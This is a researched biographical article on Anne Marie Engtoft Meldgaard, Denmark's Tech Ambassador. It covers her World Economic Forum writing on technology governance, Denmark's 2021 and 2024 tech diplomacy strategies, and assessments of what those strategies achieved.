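# Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen (now Engtoft Meldgaard): career and work as Denmark's Tech Ambassador

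## Education and work before the ambassadorship

Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard is a Danish political economist who became Denmark's Tech Ambassador in August 2020. The Tech Ambassador, a post created in 2017, represents the Danish government to technology companies and in international talks on technology. She used the surname Engtoft Larsen until about 2023, and her earlier publications appear under that name or Larsen. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark had switched to Engtoft Meldgaard by September 2023, the date of an entry in its press list, *TechPlomacy in the news* ("TechPlomacy" is the ministry's name for its technology diplomacy). She has since moved into business, and appears in Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026) as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum technology company.

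### Studies, politics and early ventures

She holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in International Business and Politics from Copenhagen Business School, and a second master's, in International Development, from the London School of Economics, according to the Danish Foreign Ministry's *Meet the Ambassador*. The ministry gives no years for the degrees. Official biographies are also the only source for her jobs before 2017. They are short and undated, so the order of those jobs is uncertain, and some probably overlapped with her studies.

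The fullest account of this period is *Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen*, a profile published by the World Economic Forum, her later employer. For four years she was co-founder and project manager of an innovation house in Copenhagen, where students worked with public bodies and companies on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims for 2030 that United Nations member states adopted in 2015. The profile does not name the house. It may have been Student&Innovation House, whose founding team raised $8 million to turn a 3,700-square-metre former police station into a centre for sustainability projects. That figure comes from CASE's *Maria Flora Andersen*, a profile of one of its co-founders that does not mention Engtoft Meldgaard.

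She also co-founded Democratic Capital, a network that pressed for responsible and environmentally sustainable investment by customer-owned pension funds, insurers and energy companies. Customers who own a company usually have some say over who runs it, so a network of ordinary savers can influence it in a way they could not if it had outside shareholders.

She advised the Red-Green Alliance, a socialist party in the Danish Parliament, on politics and communication for two years. The World Economic Forum names the party, while the foreign ministry says only that she worked as an adviser in Parliament. She also held several elected positions, serving as vice president of the Danish National Students' Union and on the boards of Copenhagen Business School and the Danish Consumer Council, which represents consumers to companies and the state. Her seat at the business school may well have been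 one of those that Danish universities reserve for students. Much of this early work involved giving students, savers or customers a voice in organisations that serve them, and she returned to that interest in her writing at the Forum.

### The World Economic Forum and its "Fourth Industrial Revolution"

Engtoft Meldgaard worked at the World Economic Forum from 2017 to 2020. *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (Wenande, 2020) also reported a three-year stay. She was a 2017 Global Leadership Fellow, part of a Forum programme that combines a full-time job at the organisation with leadership training. The Forum is a foundation near Geneva that brings together company heads, politicians, academics and campaigners, above all at its annual meeting in Davos. It has no power to make rules, and its influence comes from these gatherings, its reports and its joint projects with governments and with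 the companies whose fees support it.

Most of her job titles there contained the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's term for the economic and social change that comes with AI, biotechnology, connected devices and related technologies. Philbeck and Davis (2019), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, trace its use to a book of the same name that the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, published in January 2016. Schwab counts three earlier revolutions, based on steam, on electricity and mass production, and on computing. The fourth is supposed to differ from them by blurring the boundaries between physical, digital and biological systems.

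A 2020 Forum report, on which she was a lead author, lists eleven core technologies: AI, blockchain, the internet of things, big data, advanced materials, robotics, augmented and virtual reality, drones, 5G, synthetic biology and 3D printing. These have little in common apart from being new and often useful in combination. The term "Fourth Industrial Revolution technologies" works better as the name of a policy agenda than as a technical category, so claims about what these technologies can do are hard to test.

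In 2018 she was a "Knowledge Lead" at the World Economic Forum. Her later title, according to the Forum's page *Anne-Marie Engtoft Larsen*, was "Lead, Fourth Industrial Revolution for Sustainable Development". The foreign ministry describes the job as leading the Forum's work on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and global public goods. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so companies have little reason to supply it. Her task was to get technology companies, governments and civil society to work together on the obstacles to using new technologies for such problems. How much she achieved by convening people is hard to judge from outside.

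### The case for governing technology early

In August 2018 she and two senior Forum colleagues, Thomas Philbeck and Nicholas Davis, published a white paper on the place of values in technological development. A notice at the front attributes the views to the authors alone, so it is reasonable to read the paper as evidence of what she thought, though she had two co-authors.

In *Values, Ethics and Innovation* (2018), Philbeck, Davis and Larsen argue that people build their own priorities into technologies, which then shape what later users want and can do. They reject two views that they consider widespread among business leaders and senior policymakers. One is that technologies are mere tools that can be relied on to create opportunity. The other is that technological progress drives history and people can only adapt.

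Their main example is the car. Around 1900, steam, electric and petrol vehicles all looked like plausible replacements for the horse. Petrol won because investment, business models and political interests supported it. Engineers then had good reason to keep improving petrol engines and little reason to work on electric ones. Cities spread out and became harder to cross on foot, and economies came to depend on oil. The three argue that none of this was inevitable, because it followed from collective choices such as tax incentives and governments' prioritising of roads over public transport.

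Governments should act early if early choices are so hard to undo, but nobody knows much about a technology's effects at that stage. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of the economy and hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. According to Philbeck and colleagues, the United States has tended to let innovation run and regulate the resulting products later, while Europe has taken precautions during development, with genetically modified crops as the classic case. Philbeck and colleagues see advantages in Europe's emphasis on process, and cite the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to consider privacy from the first design stage. They hold that for AI, gene editing and geoengineering, waiting for full deployment before trying to understand and shape the effects is "simply not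 feasible".

Two years before she became a diplomat, Engtoft Meldgaard had put her name to a white paper that argued for early public intervention in AI. The paper explains why governments should act early better than it explains how they can know what to do. It recommends scenario planning, consultation with the people a technology will affect, and institutions that revise their principles as new cases arise. In one example, a city installs a network of air-quality sensors. Officials may assume that every resident will welcome it, but homeowners in poor districts have reason to fear that bad readings will lower the value of their houses. Asking them first would reveal the problem. This is sensible, but foreseeing what AI will do to a labour market is much harder than holding a residents' meeting about sensors, and the paper contains no evidence that its methods work at that scale.

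The three also write that people cannot be expected to choose products that match their values if those products are too expensive or inconvenient, a point that fits her time at the Consumer Council. Leaving the choice to the market therefore fails even when buyers care, and public policy has to bring in society's values while a technology is still being developed.

The paper is less critical of companies than this might suggest. It cites Mark Zuckerberg's remark to the US Senate in April 2018 that the real question was which regulation was right, and treats it as a sign that industry wants guidance. Philbeck and colleagues argue that companies that attend to values will earn trust, reach wider markets and face lower transaction costs, but they do not estimate the size of these gains. Their case is weakest where a company makes money from the harm itself, as with the "slot-machine" techniques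 in mobile apps that they mention. There they only ask how companies and citizens might respond constructively. A few months later, the World Economic Forum article *Policymakers can ensure the 4IR is fairer than the last three* (2019) discussed the white paper and fairly cautioned that debate about the ethics of AI and data was everywhere, but only time would show whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

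### Pointing technology at public problems

By January 2020 her attention had shifted from how people develop technologies to what they use them for. *Unlocking Technology for the Global Goals* (2020), the World Economic Forum's joint report with the consultancy PwC, lists her as one of seven lead authors ("Global Goals" is another name for the Sustainable Development Goals). PwC led the work and five of the seven came from there, so her contribution cannot be separated from theirs.

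The team first used desk research and interviews to identify where progress on the 17 goals was slow, then collected more than 300 applications of new technology that might help. They picked the leading ones for each goal by asking, among other things, whether an application already worked somewhere, how many people it could reach and whether the new technology was essential to it. Most of the applications combined several technologies, so the team also looked at combinations. For example, using AI with sensors, big data and drones allows precise environmental monitoring.

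The main finding was that existing applications could help with 70% of the 169 targets under the goals, or about 118. This figure only counts the targets for which a useful application exists, and does not estimate how much the technology would advance any of them. A target on extreme poverty counts the same whether an application could lift a million people out of it or a hundred million.

Another finding was that adoption by companies and governments was patchy and concentrated in energy, industry and healthcare, where there was money to be made. Applications that mainly benefited the public often stayed at the demonstration stage, even when they worked, because nobody had a commercial reason to pay for them. Poor data, missing infrastructure, weak governance and a shortage of skills also held back adoption. Drones were one exception. They began delivering blood in Rwanda in late 2016,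 and less than three years later drone operations were expanding in more than 23 countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

Engtoft Meldgaard made the argument more sharply in *2030* (Herweijer, Gawel and Larsen, 2020), an article published on 20 January 2020, around the Davos meeting. She and her co-authors present it as a move "from technology optimism to technology realism". They call for a "gearshift" away from the race to deploy technology for short-term growth and profit, and towards using it on society's most important problems. They ask executives to adopt responsible technology policies, direct research at social problems and make boards accountable for progress on the goals. They ask more of governments, including technology standards, conditions in public procurement, research funding, mandatory disclosure, and reform of taxes and social safety nets.

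The report attributes the problem to markets underpaying for public goods. Its measures for governments address this directly, but its measures for companies mostly do not, because they rely on executives volunteering to do what the report has shown to be unprofitable. As its own contribution, the Forum launched Frontier 2030 in Davos that month, a platform for bringing companies, governments and civil society together. The World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Tech Can Fast Track 70% of Sustainable Development Goals* (2020) presents the platform as a way to close the gap between what technology could do and the slow progress on the goals.

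### What these texts say about AI

AI is the most prominent technology in both publications. The 2018 white paper cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that AI could be worth $3 trillion to $5 trillion across nearly 20 industries. The 2020 report cites PwC's projection that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI, and PwC also led the 2020 report. The team found that AI and big data platforms could support progress on all 17 goals. Larsen and her co-authors also mention more speculative possibilities, including using AI to develop antibiotics against resistant microbes and quantum computing to find better materials for capturing carbon.

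In discussing dangers, the white paper focuses on technologies already in wide use that were dividing societies and widening inequality. It mentions existential threats from an artificial superintelligence only in passing, among "headline-grabbing concerns". It treats biased or misleading output from algorithms as an ethical problem that someone has a duty to correct, and questions the assumption that AI and robots should take over people's tasks rather than extend their abilities. By 2020 the list of harms had grown to include propaganda, surveillance, crime, warfare and job losses, and the warnings were stronger. The World Economic Forum report says that continuing the largely hands-off approach to technology risks "potentially catastrophic consequences for society". The proposals for governments include codes for algorithmic accountability and stronger safety nets for an economy that runs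 on AI.

She was also concerned with who controls the data that such systems need. *Climate data presents a $2 billion opportunity in Africa alone. Here's why*, a World Economic Forum article listed on her author page there, describes data as a currency and argues that inequality will grow if only a few people can extract, refine and store it.

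## The appointment in 2020 and the first strategy

### The post before her

In early 2017 Denmark announced that it would be the first country to send an ambassador to the technology industry. Vanian (2017), in *Denmark to Appoint a ‘Silicon Valley Ambassador’ As If Tech Was Its Own Country*, saw this as a sign that governments were starting to treat technology companies like nation states. Anders Samuelsen, the foreign minister who created the post, wanted "a more comprehensive dialogue" with companies, research institutions, cities and other governments. He hoped to understand where technology was heading and to promote Danish interests, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*.

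The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, asked Danish diplomats in 2017 whether a country in southern Europe, South-East Asia or Latin America affected daily life more than the big platforms did. Verdict, which reported the remark, added that Amazon's market value of $1.7 trillion exceeded South Korea's GDP. Klynge's question about influence makes a better case for the post than this loose comparison, because GDP is one year's output while market value reflects all the profits investors expect.

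He found some of the companies hard to reach. He told Rubin and Bojesen (2019), in *Dansk diplomati efter den teknologiske revolution*, that it took him nine months to get a meeting with a director at one of Silicon Valley's largest companies, although he had several government priorities to raise. The "arrogance" of some executives shocked him, and he called it a real democratic problem. Rubin and Bojesen also raised the objection that Denmark was treating private companies as equals of elected governments. He replied that the companies were enormously influential whether anyone liked it or not, and that direct talks could restore some democratic control over technology. The nine-month wait suggests that talks alone gave him little control.

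Klynge had more success when he brought other countries along. In April 2019 he and his Australian counterpart gathered more than 20 countries in San Francisco and took their ambassadors by bus to meet Microsoft, Facebook, Apple, Google and Symantec. He left at the end of February 2020 for a job at Microsoft. Wenande reported that he told the newspaper Politiken he had struggled to get into meaningful discussions with the companies.

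### Appointment at 33

Denmark took almost six months to name a successor. The broadcaster DR reported Engtoft Meldgaard's appointment on 22 August 2020, according to *Articles*, the press list of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador. Wenande's article followed in the CPH Post on 24 August, and the Danish embassy in Beijing introduced Engtoft Meldgaard the next day, according to Ruengchinda's *The Danish Embassy in China is looking forward...*.

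She was appointed in 2020, and accounts that give 2021 are wrong. She refers to "my appointment in 2020" in the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*. The press list dates a Politiken article about her appointment to 22 August 2021, exactly a year after DR's, but that date is almost certainly a mistake. She probably started work around October 2020, though the exact day is unclear. A Danish official in Shanghai told FST Government that her appointment dated from October, and a Berlingske headline of 3 October 2020 described her as getting ready to arm-wrestle the tech giants.

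Engtoft Larsen was 33, the youngest ambassador in Danish history, and came from the World Economic Forum. Jeppe Kofod, by then foreign minister, called for a new strategy and a relaunch. He wanted a "tech version 2.0" with clearer goals that would push the tech giants to become good global citizens. He came close to admitting that the first version had fallen short.

### The strategy of February 2021

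Kofod presented the strategy, which ran to 2023, in early February 2021. The press list dates the ministry's release to 2 February, while Danish newspapers covered the strategy on 10 February. Digital Watch's *Denmark’s Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) describes an ambassador with a global mandate, teams in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, and plans for a council of advisers. According to ScandAsia's *Denmark launches new strategy for ‘TechPlomacy’*, the strategy's central aim was to uphold the same rights, laws and principles online as offline.

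The tone was more critical of the companies than before. In *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) linked this to a wider loss of trust after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal of 2018 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Danes already had little trust in the companies. In her essay *Fælles om den digitale fremtid* (Larsen, 2021), Engtoft Meldgaard cites a 2020 study for the foreign ministry in which only 3% thought companies should set the guidelines for new technology themselves.

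She also explains there why the ministry published its goals, which diplomats rarely do. It wanted companies, citizens and other governments to be able to support the results, so it had to be open about its priorities. Publishing the goals also lets outsiders check the results. The office later reported on 21 tasks, which it calls key performance indicators (KPIs), under three themes: *Responsibility*, *Democracy* and *Security*.

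- Responsibility (tasks 1 to 8): contribute to Danish and international policy on the companies; get them to change their conduct in at least five cases; help with ten export or investment opportunities; talk with unions and employers about the welfare model; supply at least ten analyses a year; publish a catalogue of responsible Danish technology; and promote the Danish approach in the international press.
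- Democracy (tasks 9 to 15): propose a technology foreign policy for the EU; strengthen transatlantic dialogue through an annual retreat; open talks with ten European companies about an alliance; form a partnership to monitor digitally driven violence, including potential genocide; make proposals to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights online; strengthen civil society's digital resilience in developing countries; and raise responsible technology at the UN Human Rights Council.
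- Security (tasks 16 to 21): connect the industry with NATO and the EU; host a NATO visit to Silicon Valley; bring at least 20 countries together for security talks with companies; help social media companies and governments counter malign influence; put Danish authorities in touch with the five platforms that children use most; and work with other countries on protecting children online.

Most of these tasks require only a contribution, a dialogue or a meeting, so the office could complete them without any company changing its behaviour. The third task is the main exception.

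### What companies changed

*KPI 3* lists three changes in company conduct, against the office's target of five. The office worked with Google to make Greenlandic and Faroese standard languages in the Google Play Store, which helps local developers. When TikTok's algorithm was recommending footage of a Danish football star's heart attack, the office put the company in touch with Danish stakeholders to limit the footage's spread. It also helped speed up Apple's approval of CoronaPas, the Danish government's pandemic app.

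These results are real but small. Apple's approval was more a favour in an emergency than a change of conduct, and none of the three affected how a company makes money. The language case mattered most to Engtoft Meldgaard's wider argument. In *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023), she told interviewer Courtney Radsch that the biggest profits might lie in English, Spanish or French, but that large platforms also had a duty to Greenland's roughly 35,000 speakers of an Inuit language. The market would not make companies serve these speakers, so someone had to ask them to do it.

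There may have been other changes. In *KPI 20* the office reports that it helped solve several urgent cases in which content on social media threatened Danish children. The office does not name the platforms or say what they did, perhaps to protect the children, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The same page lists visits by three Danish ministers to Silicon Valley platforms to discuss child safety.

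The commercial results are more limited than the target of ten opportunities would suggest. *KPI 4* lists one clear investment. Atom Computing, an American quantum computing company, set up its European offices in Copenhagen after meeting Denmark's digitalisation minister on a programme the office had arranged. The other entries are mostly coordination with trade colleagues, events and speeches. The office says its speeches used Danish businesses as examples, but one company it names, Klarna, is Swedish.

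### What governments did together

The office had more to report from its work with other governments. At home, according to *KPI 1*, it contributed to a white paper with nine principles for relations between democracies and Big Tech, and to a cross-ministry taskforce. It also worked on a 2022 media agreement under which the government formally asked the leading platforms for more transparency and better access for researchers. The office does not report how the platforms responded.

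The office notes in *KPI 2* that it supplied "insights and perspectives" in Brussels for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, EU laws that regulate online platforms and the market power of the largest ones. These laws bind companies, which no ambassador can do, but so many governments and lobbyists worked on them that Denmark's share is impossible to isolate. In *KPI 9*, the office makes the stronger claim that it led the effort to give the EU its own digital diplomacy. All 27 member states backed the idea, and the EU then opened an office in Silicon Valley.

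Klynge's bus trip became the Cyber and Tech Retreat, an annual meeting that Denmark runs with Australia. According to *KPI 10*, the participants turned it into a formal network of ambassadors from more than 20 countries in 2022. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now says that more than 30 countries attend the retreat. A company can put off a meeting with one small country more easily than a meeting with 30 countries.

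On security, the office reports in *KPI 16* that it hosted David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, hybrid and cyber, in Silicon Valley and briefed NATO's innovation board. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, much of its dialogue with security companies concerned cyber support for Ukraine, and it brought the industry into consultations between the United States and the Nordic and Baltic countries (*KPI 18*). In her opening remarks to a parliamentary committee on 8 February 2024, Engtoft Meldgaard said that NATO had paid more attention to new technologies at Denmark's prompting, and that this had helped bring a quantum technology accelerator to Denmark under NATO's DIANA innovation programme (*Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger til det tekniske møde med Folketingets Digitaliseringsudvalg*, Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

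Two tasks clearly fell short. On the European alliance, the office reports in *KPI 11* only that it "initiated dialogue" with leading companies, and names none. In *KPI 12*, it admits that it set up no coalition to monitor potential genocide and did not have the impact it envisaged. Work on spyware is harder to match to a task, because none of the 21 tasks mentions spyware by name. Engtoft Meldgaard told Euronews in 2024 that tech diplomacy included work with the US government to curb spyware, but gave no details.

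### Tech for Democracy

The office's largest project, Tech for Democracy, began with a conference in Copenhagen in November 2021. It was Denmark's main contribution to the Summit for Democracy, a series of international meetings that the Biden administration had started. Denmark wanted governments, companies and campaigners to agree that technology should strengthen democracy and human rights, and then to act on that agreement during a "Year of Action".

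The fullest account is *Tech for Democracy*, by the DIIS researchers Fejerskov, Pejstrup and Tjalve, who analysed the signatories' survey answers and interviewed more than 30 participants. DIIS wrote the report in collaboration with the foreign ministry, and the researchers stress that it is not a formal evaluation. Their warm praise for Denmark's ambition makes their criticisms more convincing.

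Participants could sign the Copenhagen Pledge, and 202 did. The researchers count 98 civil society organisations, 65 companies and other private organisations, 33 pledges on behalf of national governments and 13 academic institutions. These add up to 209, perhaps because a few signatories chose two categories. Denmark and the United States each had 24 signatories, and Ghana had 14.

Signing required little of signatories, who chose from six areas of commitment. The two most popular were sharing best practice and applying democratic values and human rights to technology, each chosen by around 80%. Only 58% chose the more demanding task of developing digital public goods for taking part in democracy online. Only three signatories explicitly pledged funding as a key part of their commitment.

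Ten "Action Coalitions" did most of the work. One surveyed more than 7,000 civil society organisations in over 100 countries about how digitalisation affected them, and another drafted guidance on involving civil society when developers assess the effects of AI on human rights. Two dealt with online abuse of women. One of these, the Global Partnership for Action on Gender-based Online Harassment and Abuse, was supported by the United States, Britain and Australia. It held meetings on how to collect comparable data and published a collection of best practices. The other, under the aid organisation DanChurchAid, studied the harassment and censorship of women who defend human rights. It interviewed partners and staff from countries including Ukraine, Kenya and Cambodia, and recommended that companies hire moderators who understand local languages and cultures.

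The initiative came closest to changing company behaviour after Russia invaded Ukraine. The foreign ministry and the organisation International Media Support held closed online meetings on disinformation between Ukrainian officials, campaigners and leading technology companies. Fejerskov and colleagues report that "concrete measures" followed in how platforms and devices were monitored, including efforts to identify and amplify credible voices, but they do not say which company took which measure.

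Otherwise the companies' commitment was mixed. Many coalitions struggled to start a dialogue with them, and getting them on board took much lobbying. Some praised the initiative, but few set aside resources for it, and the industry was laying off ethics and human rights staff at the time. Denmark did little to monitor whether signatories kept their promises, so the researchers concluded that the pledge's impact was "yet to be seen". They also found that the coalitions often used organisations from poorer countries to run local pilot projects but seldom put them in charge. One interviewee said the timetable made things harder because "we needed a year of preparation before a year of action".

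Engtoft Meldgaard gave the parliamentary committee a more favourable summary in 2024. She said that Tech for Democracy, which culminated in the second Summit for Democracy in 2023, had gathered more than 200 partners, strengthened transatlantic cooperation and launched more than ten public-private partnerships. She gave no example of a company that had changed a product or policy because of the initiative.

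### Her view of Big Tech's power and duties

In her interview with Radsch, Engtoft Meldgaard explained why a country should conduct diplomacy with companies. She said states have always sent envoys to places where they had something at stake, and a few companies now shape Danish society, markets and democracy, in some cases more than other countries do. Yet "they don't hold the same legitimacy as a country would", because citizens cannot vote them in or out, and people in California don't go to work thinking about what matters most to Danes. She therefore argued that governments should set the limits, which she considered normal because Europe regulates every other industry.

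She thinks the companies' duties go beyond obeying the law. They should design for privacy and collect less personal data, and she thought some were beginning to accept this, with Apple ahead of the rest. A service that needs to know whether a user is over 18, for example, could use a digital identity to check only that. In her view, platforms should also employ moderators who understand Danish and other small languages, because a democracy depends on such moderation when its debates take place on those platforms.

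She doubted that bargaining between unequal parties would work. European publishers had won a right to payment from platforms for their journalism, but she estimated that the money paid for about one journalist per outlet per year. She preferred open-source software and public digital infrastructure, so that small communities could build things for themselves instead of negotiating with large technology companies. This continues the argument of her 2018 white paper that people have to build society's values into a technology while they are still developing it. Her view is in some tension with her job as ambassador, which was to negotiate with those companies on behalf of a small country.

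### The dispute over the post's influence

In 2021, DIIS argued that the first phase of tech diplomacy had failed because the companies "did not want to engage in diplomatic relations" and because Denmark had set goals far beyond its influence. It advised the new ambassador to stop relying on conversations with Silicon Valley's leaders and to concentrate on inequality, where Danish diplomacy and aid already had experience and partners. The ministry kept a much broader programme.

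Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs the non-profit DiploFoundation, told Euronews that Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with technology companies because that is the EU's job. He said individual states have room for their own laws mainly in cybersecurity. His foundation had counted 63 countries with a presence in Silicon Valley in 2023, so Denmark was no longer unusual in having one.

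Engtoft Meldgaard accepts much of this. She told the committee in 2024 that the companies were "10 steps ahead" of governments and held unprecedented power over vital functions of society, and she welcomed the EU's laws as a way to correct the imbalance. But she argued to Radsch that laws take years and are never perfect, so governments need to talk to companies in the meantime and expect more of them than the law requires. This is a good reason for Denmark to talk, but it explains less well why a company should listen when doing so costs it money. In the three cases in *KPI 3*, companies seem to have helped mostly when it cost them little. Her better answer is the office's work through the EU and the network of ambassadors, where Denmark's size matters less.

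Fejerskov and colleagues found that Denmark, as a small country, could deal with technology companies more directly and flexibly than larger countries could, and that the ambassador's network brought together people whom other agencies could not have assembled. This closeness to companies also exposed her office to criticism that it was sometimes too aligned with the industry. The researchers also saw a dilemma in the approach, because the changes companies accept most readily are likely to be the least radical.

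The companies themselves were polite. In a headline of 30 August 2021, Politiken attributed the words "When Denmark speaks, we listen" to tech giants and added that this went all the way to the top. Companies that put real effort into Tech for Democracy told the DIIS researchers that they valued what they had learned. In 2023 Engtoft Meldgaard said the dialogue had matured enough for her team in California to handle the daily work without her. Access had probably improved since Klynge's nine-month wait, though companies have an incentive to tell a Danish diplomat or newspaper that they are listening.

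## The second strategy and the move to a quantum company

### From Silicon Valley to Copenhagen

Engtoft Meldgaard spent her first years as ambassador in Silicon Valley and moved to the foreign ministry in Copenhagen on 1 August 2023. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador announced the move without giving the year, but it must have been 2023, because Lars Løkke Rasmussen became foreign minister in December 2022 and the next strategy, which the office promised for "later this year", came out in May 2024.

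Løkke Rasmussen said the main reason for the move was the growing role of technology issues in the EU. The office wanted its ambassador closer to Brussels and the Nordic countries, and more active in Asia and Africa. Her California team stayed in place, and she planned to visit regularly.

Ambassadors normally live where they are accredited, so the move made an unusual embassy more like an ordinary part of the ministry. By August 2026, an organisation chart from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2026) showed Techplomacy as one of many units, alongside those for security policy and economic security.

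### What the 2024 strategy changed

The second strategy, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024), has four parts with three priorities each:

- Industry: strengthen the geopolitical dialogue with technology companies, promote Europe as a technological leader, and represent Danish strengths abroad.
- New technologies: work for responsible global governance of AI, strengthen international cooperation on quantum technology, and follow other new technologies early enough to represent Danish interests.
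- Security: help NATO and the EU work with industry on critical technology, cooperate with cybersecurity companies, and expand cyber diplomacy.
- Global norms: strengthen the EU in international technology policy, protect digital rights and common standards, and cooperate with more countries.

Much of the second strategy continued the 2021 programme. The ministry still wanted companies to protect privacy and children, counter disinformation and be more open about their algorithms. But it now gave far more attention to Europe's own technology industry. The ministry wrote that the EU had become a global leader in technology legislation, but that "it is not enough to be those who make the rules".

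The strategy illustrates this worry with a chart of the 30 most valuable listed technology companies in February 2024. Of these, 22 were American and only three were European: ASML, SAP and Arm. Together they were worth about $790 billion, roughly a quarter of Microsoft's value. When nearly all the leading companies are based elsewhere, European governments have little to bargain with except access to their market.

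The ministry's remedies included lower burdens and costs for companies, a larger internal market and more joint EU research. It did not say which burdens it would remove. This omission is awkward because the ministry praises the EU's technology laws in the same strategy, and companies often count such laws among their burdens.

The ministry also returned to the idea of an alliance with European companies, which had made little progress under the first strategy. It planned to bring leading European technology companies together to discuss Europe's position and possible collaboration with governments. It wanted to prioritise its work for European industry before and during Denmark's EU presidency in 2025. The commercial work continued after the presidency. According to IT-Branchen's *The EU Tech Business Offer*, the ministry's "Tech Department" and the European Commission invited companies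 to an event in Copenhagen on 12 March 2026 about a new EU scheme to help European technology companies expand abroad.

Her duties therefore became broader and harder to assess. Unlike the first strategy, the second has no numerical targets that outsiders could check. Most of its verbs are "strengthen", "promote" and "support", and the office could claim to have done all three even if little had changed.

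### AI and quantum technology first

The tasks under the first strategy followed broad themes. The second strategy also ranks technologies. AI and quantum technology come first because the ministry considers Denmark strong in both and expects them to be unusually disruptive. Advanced biotechnology, microchips and space technology come next. The ministry also singles out four areas of use: digital infrastructure, digital platforms, online disinformation and cybersecurity.

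The ministry planned to pursue Danish priorities on AI in international forums and in talks with the leading companies, aiming to agree on norms, rules and standards. It also planned to hire an AI specialist who understood the technology in depth and could explain what it meant for foreign and security policy. This was a sensible step for a small office, since its counterparts in industry know far more about the systems they sell than most diplomats do.

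The strategy calls for attention to the "short- and long-term systemic risks" of AI without defining them. It describes the dangers of personally targeted disinformation, new cybersecurity problems, misuse, and the growing difficulty of telling true from false online. It does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, and the ministry proposes no particular rule for the most capable models. Because the strategy states the ministry's position, it is a poor guide to how worried Engtoft Meldgaard herself was about AI.

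Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small particles, such as electrons and photons, to compute, measure or communicate in ways that ordinary devices cannot. The ministry hoped it would help in areas such as drug development, climate modelling and logistics. It also warned that future quantum computers could break existing encryption. Diplomats therefore have a reason to care about the technology long before it is useful to most companies.

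The main instrument was the International Quantum Hub, a foreign ministry team that the government created under its national quantum strategy. The hub was to arrange cooperation with other leading quantum countries, contribute to security work in the EU and NATO, and attract foreign companies to Denmark. Like the AI work, the hub was to get its own technical specialist. It could build on a 2022 quantum agreement with the United States, Denmark's part in drafting principles for cooperation among 13 countries, and the NATO accelerator Denmark already hosted.

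These aims can conflict. Denmark needs foreign partners, capital and researchers because, as the ministry acknowledged, it cannot develop quantum technology alone. But the ministry also wanted to stop European technology from reaching competitors without permission, and it expected more demand for export controls, investment screening and research security. It wrote of finding a "balance" but did not explain how it would decide hard cases, such as an American investor's offer to buy a promising Danish company.

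### Companies, alliances and the UN

*Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, describes two sides to the office's work. The office raised issues and built relationships with companies, as an embassy does with a government. It also tried to influence international technology policy through the EU, NATO, the UN and agreements with individual governments.

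The war in Ukraine made the talks with companies more urgent. The ministry noted that a private business owner could decide whether Ukrainian soldiers had internet access at the front. Technology companies had helped to defend Ukraine, but the ministry saw "no guarantees" that they would do the same in a future crisis. Denmark therefore intended to press them to keep supporting Ukraine and not to overlook conflicts that get less attention. The strategy gives Denmark no means other than persuasion to hold companies to this.

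Cybersecurity companies were more natural partners. They are often the first to notice an attack, and the ministry considered their technical insight comparable to that of major intelligence agencies. It wanted them to share information about threats faster, partly so that Denmark and its allies could hold attackers accountable. It also planned to hold regular cyber talks with Britain, Ukraine and the United States, and to play a larger part in the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international effort against criminals who lock up data and demand payment.

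The office had helped to start the EU's digital diplomacy. Member states launched that policy in July 2022 through Council conclusions, which are formal statements of their shared position, and called for a stronger version in 2023. Denmark now wanted to build on it with a common European position on global rules for AI and quantum technology. It also wanted NATO to take more responsibility for how its members develop and use technologies with both civilian and military purposes.

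At the UN, Denmark also worked mainly through the EU. Its priority in 2024 was the Global Digital Compact, a set of common principles for the internet and new technologies that UN members planned to adopt that September. Denmark wanted the compact to protect human rights and to keep companies, technical experts and civil society involved in running the internet. Otherwise those decisions would be left to governments, some of which shut down the internet before elections.

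The ministry put money into its digital rights work through the Digital Democracy Initiative, an offshoot of Tech for Democracy. The initiative had 300 million kroner for 2023 to 2026 to help civil society groups in developing countries and crisis regions use technology. It was probably more substantial than the Copenhagen Pledge.

Engtoft Meldgaard's office and Australia continued to jointly run the annual Cyber and Tech Retreat and lead the network of cyber and tech ambassadors. The second strategy added short fellowships in Silicon Valley for officials from selected partner countries, who could use Denmark's contacts there. Denmark had spent years building those contacts, and sharing them was an easy way for a small country to be useful to larger ones.

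The ministry also sought partnerships with a few big countries outside the West, naming Brazil, India and Kenya. It hoped to agree with them on norms for technology and to sell Danish digital products. A 2022 Ipsos survey printed in the strategy suggests that agreement on AI may be difficult, because governments whose voters are optimistic about AI may see less need for European caution. In India 71% of respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and in Brazil 57% did, compared with 33% in the Netherlands and 31% in France.

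### Changes in the office

Beijing disappeared from the list of offices, probably between late 2024 and the first half of 2025. In October 2024 the *Team* page of Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still placed the team in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, though its entry for the global team mentioned only the first two. A biography on Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page still included Beijing in September 2025, but conferences often reuse old biographies. By July 2026 the ministry's biography of the ambassador listed only Silicon Valley and Copenhagen.

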